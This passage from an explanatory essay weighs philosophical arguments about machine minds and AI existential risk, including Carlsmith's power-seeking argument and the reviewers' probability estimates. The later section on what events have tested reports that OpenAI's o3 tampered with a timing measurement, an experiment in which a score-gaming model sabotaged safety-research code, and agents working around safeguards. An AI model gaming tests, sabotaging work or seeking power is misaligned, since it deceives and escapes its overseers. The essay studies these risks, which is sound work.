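2. Then one could use it on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to look at samples of inputs and outputs and decide whether some short program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One would run the learning method on the samples and test the program it produced.
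3. An earlier theorem implies that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, meaning that the cost of solving it grows out of all proportion to the size of the problem.
4. So no feasible method solves the learning problem.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and will be wrong about human behaviour in exponentially many situations.

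Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof changes its subject between steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is about learning from human behaviour, but step 2 requires the method to handle data from any source that an efficient process could generate. Human behaviour is much more orderly than such sources need to be. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of the game. The proof therefore shows that some sources of data are too hard for any feasible method, but not that human behaviour is one of them.

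Guerzhoy tests the reasoning by replacing human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The same reasoning then "proves" that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, though programs learned to do so years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

One could try to repair the proof by finding an unlearnable part of human behaviour. A machine could never learn to predict messages that people encrypt with a secret random key, for example, but that would show nothing interesting about minds. A better repair would need a precise definition of "human-like" and an argument that no learning method suits the particular structure of human behaviour. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning will succeed. The rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational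 Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original.

Guerzhoy's later paper adds an objection from evolution. If no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human language, then either a widely believed conjecture about computation is false or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. This objection is less decisive because evolution, unlike Dr. Ingenia, did not have to copy the behaviour of an existing species.

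Observations can hardly refute the theorem itself, because intractability is about how the computation required grows as situations become more complex, and a system could succeed at any fixed level of complexity without contradicting it. For the same reason, we can't predict from the theorem alone how human-like the systems of the next few decades will be. Van Rooij and colleagues also tell readers who find an AI very human-like that they have not tested it critically enough. Readers who always follow that advice will never count an AI's success as evidence against the theory.

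Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus, and van Rooij and colleagues all conclude that no machine of some very broad kind can do a certain thing. This claim is so general that a single machine can be a counterexample. Defending it requires ruling out methods that nobody has yet thought of, whereas Turing needed only one method to work. This helps explain why later developments have counted against such arguments.

### Searle's Chinese room

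In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out answers that a native speaker would find perfectly natural. Searle thought it obvious that the man understands no Chinese, and used the case in an argument that he later set out roughly like this:

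1. A computer program works only by manipulating symbols according to their shapes.
2. Understanding requires grasping what symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shapes is not enough, by itself, for grasping what they mean.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle assumed from the start of his Chinese room story that the answers were flawless, so he made no prediction that events could refute. A language model that writes excellent Chinese is just what he described. People who took him to mean that we could always tell a computer from a human in conversation misread him.

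The dispute is about step 3. Many critics say that the man is only one part of a larger system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room, so that he was the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. The critics can answer that his body would then contain a second understanding that he is unaware of. Each side rejects the other's verdict on an imaginary case, and those verdicts may be unstable because the case separates fluent conversation from the feeling of comprehension that normally accompanies it.

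In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 67.1% of about 1,030 respondents said the Chinese room does not understand, 17.8% said it does, and 14.9% gave some other answer. Bourget and Chalmers also asked which groups have at least some conscious members. The table gives the answers for six of these groups.

| Group | Accept that some are conscious (%) | Reject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 88.6 | 3.9 |
| Newborn babies | 84.3 | 4.9 |
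| Future AI systems | 39.2 | 26.8 |
| Flies | 34.5 | 38.4 |
| Plants | 7.2 | 79.7 |
| Current AI systems | 3.4 | 82.4 |

If the same people had answered both questions, at least 6% would have said both that the room does not understand and that some future AI will be conscious. These answers are compatible, because Searle denied only that running a program is enough for understanding, and he accepted that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think. Understanding and consciousness may also be different things.

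"Current" in that survey meant the systems of late 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, so the 3.4% is weak evidence of what philosophers think of today's models. In 2024 Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The researchers' median answers were 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100, and the public's were 5%, 30% and 60%. By 2034 people will know what AI systems can do, but they may still have no agreed way to find out whether any AI system has experiences.

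## How far the record applies to arguments about advanced AI

Language models have settled several old disputes about what machines can do. People now argue about what far more capable machines would do to us, and nobody can check the answer yet. Philosophy's record counts against these arguments only if they are similar enough to arguments about free will or God. One of the arguments about AI is unusually easy to examine, because its author assigned a probability to every premise and his critics then assigned their own.

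### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make plans to reach objectives, and they understand what power over people would let them do. Slightly reworded, the argument is:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (timelines, 65%).
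2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them (incentives, 80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (alignment difficulty, 40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth (high-impact failures, 65%).
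5. Nearly all of humanity will permanently lose power as a result (disempowerment, 40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (catastrophe, 95%).

Each percentage assumes that the earlier premises are true, so one can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

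The first two premises are forecasts about engineering and money. Premise 3 relies much more on armchair reasoning. Resources help with almost any goal, and so does avoiding being switched off, so a system whose goals differ from what its makers wanted may try to get power they never meant it to have. Premise 6 is a value judgment, since someone could think that a world run by AI might still go well.

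### How far the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, invited other people to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects twelve of the reviews. Their overall probabilities range from 0.00002%, given by the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, given by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The highest is nearly four million times the lowest, and the median is just under 3%.

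Four of the twelve reviewers are academic philosophers. The table compares their answers with Carlsmith's and with the median answers of 21 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) who reviewed the report in 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith (%) | Levinstein (%) | Tarsney (%) | Wallace (%) | Thorstad (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65 | 75 | 55 | 10 | 75 | 80 |
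| 2. Incentives | 80 | 65 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40 | 65 | 50 | 30 | 0.1 | 58 |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65 | 80 | 40 | 95 | 30 | 25 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40 | 50 | 50 | 75 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95 | 90 | 80 | – | 98 | 40 |
| Overall | 5 | 12 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.00002 | 1 |

Three of the four philosophers ended up fairly close to Carlsmith, but some of that agreement is accidental. David Wallace's 2% mostly reflects doubt that anyone will be able to build such systems by 2070. If they do become feasible, Wallace's other answers imply a 17% chance that humanity loses power, about twice Carlsmith's 8%. Thorstad thinks the systems probably will be feasible, but almost completely rejects premises 3 and 5. If Thorstad had given those two premises 40% each, as Carlsmith did, the result would be about 0.7%.

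So the argument has the weakness that Chalmers finds in philosophical arguments: an able critic can easily deny some premise, and different critics deny different ones. But several of the premises they deny are factual claims. If someone builds the systems in 2035, Wallace will have to revise that 10%, whereas no comparable event could force a compatibilist to revise their view.

Part of the spread in estimates may come from how the argument is divided into steps. If catastrophe requires six steps and a cautious person never goes above 80% on any of them, she can give catastrophe at most 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If she instead lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, she can give survival at most 26%, so catastrophe gets at least 74%. Soares thinks the second list is more natural. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agrees that the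 risk is at least 5% but calls that number much too low. Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, was surprised that his own answers multiplied out to only 0.4%, since he would have guessed a couple of percent.

According to *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, people who discussed a computer model based on Carlsmith's premises agreed that its structure leans toward optimism. They didn't think switching to a list of conditions for survival would fix this, because that would lean toward pessimism.

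The reviewers' answers show that careful readers of the same long report can differ by far more than any multiplication error could explain. But Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so their answers can't show what philosophers or AI researchers in general would say.

### Words, imagined systems and the people who check

Some of the reviewers' disagreement was about what "plan" means. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that plan, and Garfinkel compares two versions of AlphaGo, the go program, to show why the term is hard to apply. One simulates possible continuations before it moves, while the other immediately plays the move its neural network proposes. Garfinkel says that a planner can improve its decision by thinking longer, without learning anything new, so only the first version clearly plans. Daniel Kokotajlo replies that a large enough network might run something like simulations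 internally. Carlsmith uses "plan" in a looser sense that would cover such a network.

This is much like the dispute over "free", and Garfinkel suspects that it causes more disagreement about AI risk than people realise. It is easier to get past, though, because both sides can stop using the word "plan" and test whether a particular system chooses better when it has more time. The dispute over "free" is harder because no experiment shows whether free action requires being the ultimate source of what one does.

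The reviewers also had to judge systems that nobody had built. Verdicts on imaginary cases tend to be unstable when the case separates features that normally go together, and here the reader has to imagine great intelligence without human motives. The reviewers disagree about how much we can learn from the obvious comparison, our own species. Garfinkel doubts the analogy with human evolution, and Ben Levinstein wants more attention given to the fact that humans aren't especially power-seeking.

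Arguments about advanced AI required less imagination by 2026. Cotra (2026) recalls in *Science and speculation* that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a human in the loop, and people have now done all three.

Philosophy also has an advantage in who checks its arguments. Thousands of specialists have spent decades looking for flaws in arguments about free will, and hardly any of them will gain or lose money by the outcome. Many of the people best placed to judge arguments about AI work for companies that sell it, and others have built careers on warning about it.

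Many AI experts also don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard name for the idea behind premise 3, that power is useful for almost any goal. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, so the disagreement might shrink if both sides studied each other's reasons.

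### Eight weeks of discussion

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*). The worried participants were all specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and people in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. For eight weeks, both groups read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

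| Group | Median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start (%) | At the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25 | 20 |
| Sceptical | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with argument. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because AI risk had started to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

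Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of them doesn't explain the result. The two sides also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

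The worried participants were also more willing than the sceptics to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help forecast the future, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. One of the best tests the groups could find was whether an independent evaluator would report such abilities by 2030. Yet learning the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between the groups only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

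This closely resembles the persistent disagreement among philosophers, but two facts weaken the comparison. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people for their strong disagreement, so we can infer little from the study about how undecided people respond to the arguments. Scientists who collaborate with their opponents don't often change sides either, even when they can collect data together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

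Later surveys asked different people different questions, so they can't show whether the original groups have changed their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026. The two groups largely agreed about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the median expert gave a 2% chance if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

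People will know by 2030 which of those two scenarios came closer. So far, superforecasters have been too cautious about the speed of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that standard by 2025. In October 2026, Todd likewise found in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had.

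The 2022 tournament doesn't support the conclusion that the specialists are also right about the danger. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views about long-term risks were all close to zero. Predicting how fast AI will improve seems to be a different skill from predicting what it will do to us, or at least nobody has shown that people who are good at one are good at the other.

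### What events have tested

The best reason not to treat Carlsmith's argument as ordinary philosophy is that parts of it have consequences people can observe. One idea that supports premise 3 began as armchair reasoning and has since had a fairly thorough test:

1. Developers train a model by scoring what it does and strengthening whatever raises the score.
2. A score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. A program can pass every test, for instance, without doing its job.
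3. If the model comes across a way to raise the score without doing the job, training will strengthen that too.
4. So models trained on a score will tend to learn to game it.

Wiener's warning in 1960 was close to this, and the program that circled in a lagoon instead of finishing its boat race was an early example, though a critic could have dismissed it as a toy. In June 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of research engineering tasks. In one, the model was supposed to make a program faster but tampered with the time measurement instead. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, all ten of its answers were no, so it hadn't simply misunderstood the task.

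On another set of tasks, o3 cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts, or 0.7%. METR suspected that the rates differed because o3 could see exactly how the first set was scored. The armchair argument correctly predicted gaming, but nobody could have used it to predict whether the rate would be 0.7% or 30%.

In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of the tests, although nobody had trained it to do that. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. The experiment gives some support to both sides, since the problem spread further than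 one might expect but a simple remedy removed much of it.

By May 2026 Cotra could cite thousands of public examples of AI agents "lying, cheating, and working around safeguards" to complete their tasks. Few armchair claims about free will have ever received such empirical support. But people remember predictions that came true more readily than those that failed. Cotra also notes that much speculative writing from ten or fifteen years earlier imagined superintelligence arriving suddenly and without warning, which is very unlike the gradual and public development that followed.

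Gaming a score is also very different from taking over the world. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems game their scores but no public example of a system seeking power against its makers' wishes, and the case for expecting such power-seeking was still conceptual. Later experiments have narrowed the gap, but premises 5 and 6 are about a world that doesn't exist, and no laboratory experiment can reproduce all of humanity losing control.

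The final conclusion is also hard to test. Humanity will probably reach 2070 safely whether the risk is 5%, as Carlsmith estimates, or 0.1%, so survival would barely help us tell which figure is right. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the higher figure, but it would come too late to be useful.

Feedback may also arrive too slowly to guide decisions. Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of global warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, and Cotra dates the scientific consensus to about eighty years later. Any harm from AI could come much faster. Cotra still thinks researchers have a chance of agreeing in time, because AI's rapid progress also gives them a lot to study.

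### What doubt does to a probability

A reader who thinks arguments like Carlsmith's are often unsound can use Ord and colleagues' formula to work out how much that should matter. The formula averages the argument's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI with her own background probability, weighted by the chance that the argument is sound. Since these arguments end in a probability, "sound" here has to mean that no flaw in the theory, the model or the calculation would change the figure.

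Suppose that an alarming argument puts the risk at 50%. The reader gives it a 20% chance of being sound, which is not harsh by the standards of arguments for bold answers in philosophy. Her background probability is 5%. Then

P(X) = 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.14

or 14%. Now suppose that she reads a reassuring argument instead, which puts the risk at 0.1%, and trusts it just as little:

P(X) = 0.001 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 0.04

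or about 4%. Doubt has lowered the alarming figure and raised the reassuring one. If a is the argument's figure, b the background probability and s the chance that the argument is sound, the formula becomes

P(X) = b + s(a − b)

The reader starts at probability b and moves only a fraction s of the way toward a, the probability the argument supports. If b is 5% and s is 20%, the alarming argument, which supports 50%, raises her estimate by 9 percentage points to 14%. The reassuring one, which supports 0.1%, lowers it by about 1 point to about 4%.

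Philosophy's record weakens reassuring arguments about AI as much as it weakens warnings, but people who cite it to dismiss the warnings usually don't apply it to the reassurances. On these figures, the reassuring argument was wrong by a factor of 40. The result depends heavily on the background probability, as the table shows for the same two arguments.

| Background probability (%) | After the alarming argument (%) | After the reassuring argument (%) |
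|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 14 | 4 |
| 20 | 26 | 16 |

The alarming column never falls below 10%, because a one-in-five chance that a 50% estimate is right contributes 10% by itself. To bring the result under 1%, a reader would need to give the argument less than a 2% chance of being sound. By the same reasoning, anyone who agrees with Thorstad's 0.00002% can give Carlsmith's 5% at most a one-in-250,000 chance of being correct. Philosophy's record can't justify that much confidence, so the confidence would have to come from identifying what is wrong with particular premises.

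Some people worry that this reasoning lets anyone frighten us into action by inventing a large enough disaster, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection is about tiny probabilities, and that people claim far larger ones for AI. This is a fair reply to someone who puts the risk at 10%, but it doesn't help against a sceptic who thinks that figure came from a bad argument.

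The conclusion then depends on where the background probability comes from. Estimating it from similar cases moves the reference class problem from the argument to the background probability, since the participants in the 2023 discussion disagreed about which cases are similar. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinctions that followed when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on most continents. Different ways of choosing and combining such comparisons put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in six.

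Expert forecasts don't quite provide a background probability that is independent of the arguments about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts gave a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Four leading AI models, asked a similar question, gave a median of 12.3%. But the experts had already heard the arguments, and the models were trained on text that contains them. A reader who started from 5% and then adjusted it for Carlsmith's argument would be counting that argument twice.

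A reader might do better to admit that she has no single figure for the background probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, imagines a die that you know has a star on one side and none on two others. The other three sides might have stars, so the chance of rolling one could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance of this kind. If the reader can say only that her background probability lies between 0.1% and 20%, she should then report 10 to 26% after the alarming argument, not 14%. A range is less satisfying than a single number, but it shows that her ignorance of the background probability matters more than the second digit of her answer.

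### When to distrust a persuasive argument

Some writers think that most people shouldn't try to weigh such arguments. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* how he used to read books that rewrote ancient history. Each book convinced him, then the rebuttal did, and then the reply to the rebuttal. He concluded that in a field he didn't know, false arguments sounded as good to him as true ones, so finding an argument convincing was no evidence that it was true. He stopped trying to judge and returned to the experts' view, which he had held before.

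This is the extreme case of Skene's objection about base rates. If false claims have persuasive arguments as often as true ones, s is zero in the formula, and a persuasive argument leaves the reader at her background probability.

Alexander's advice to defer to experts works well for ancient history, where historians agree about most of what an amateur might doubt, but it gives much less guidance about AI. A reader who ignored Carlsmith's argument and deferred to experts would find a median estimate of 5%, with enormous disagreement around it. She would have stopped thinking about the argument and still reached the same estimate, because Carlsmith's was also 5%.

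The policy also has a drawback for everyone else. If nobody had taken Arrhenius seriously until there was a consensus, a consensus might never have formed. Alexander accepts this, and is glad that some people follow arguments to strange conclusions, since they are the ones who discover when something everybody believes is wrong. His advice is therefore best for people who can't check an argument and don't intend to learn how. Someone with time to study premise 3 and the experiments on cheating has better evidence than how convincing the report felt.

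Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposes something less drastic in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), which contrasts two ways of deciding. A sequence thinker builds one model, takes her best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows, as Carlsmith does in his multiplication. A cluster thinker looks at the question from several angles, some crude, and weighs their conclusions against one another. She also limits how far any uncertain angle can move her, however extreme its conclusion. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another gets no more weight than an argument that it is ten times as important.

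Someone assessing arguments about advanced AI might consider Carlsmith's model alongside the fate of less intelligent species, the experiments on cheating, the long history of failed predictions of doom, and market interest rates, which some people think would be higher if investors expected the world to change completely. A mistake in one of the model's premises would then have a limited effect on the overall conclusion.

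Many weak arguments are better than one strong argument only if they can fail separately. Suppose a reader gives a conclusion a 5% probability (odds of 1 to 19) and then finds four considerations that would each double the odds. If the considerations are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 19, or 46%. If all four depend on the assumption that AI systems will pursue goals as people do, they count for little more than one, and the odds should rise only to about 2 to 19, or 10%. Arguments about AI often share assumptions like this, and the expert survey found that respondents' answers about goals, self-preservation and whether systems could be switched off were correlated.

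Limiting extreme conclusions protects people from bad arguments, but it also weakens good ones. In 1896 nearly every crude comparison would have counted against Arrhenius, since people had burned coal for centuries without noticing any change in the climate. Karnofsky concedes that although people who rely on cluster thinking often have reasonable beliefs about subjects they hardly know, they "don't improve nearly as much with more study". A reader new to AI may be wise to start with cluster thinking, but if she spends years on the subject, she will need to examine individual arguments and find out which of their premises are true.
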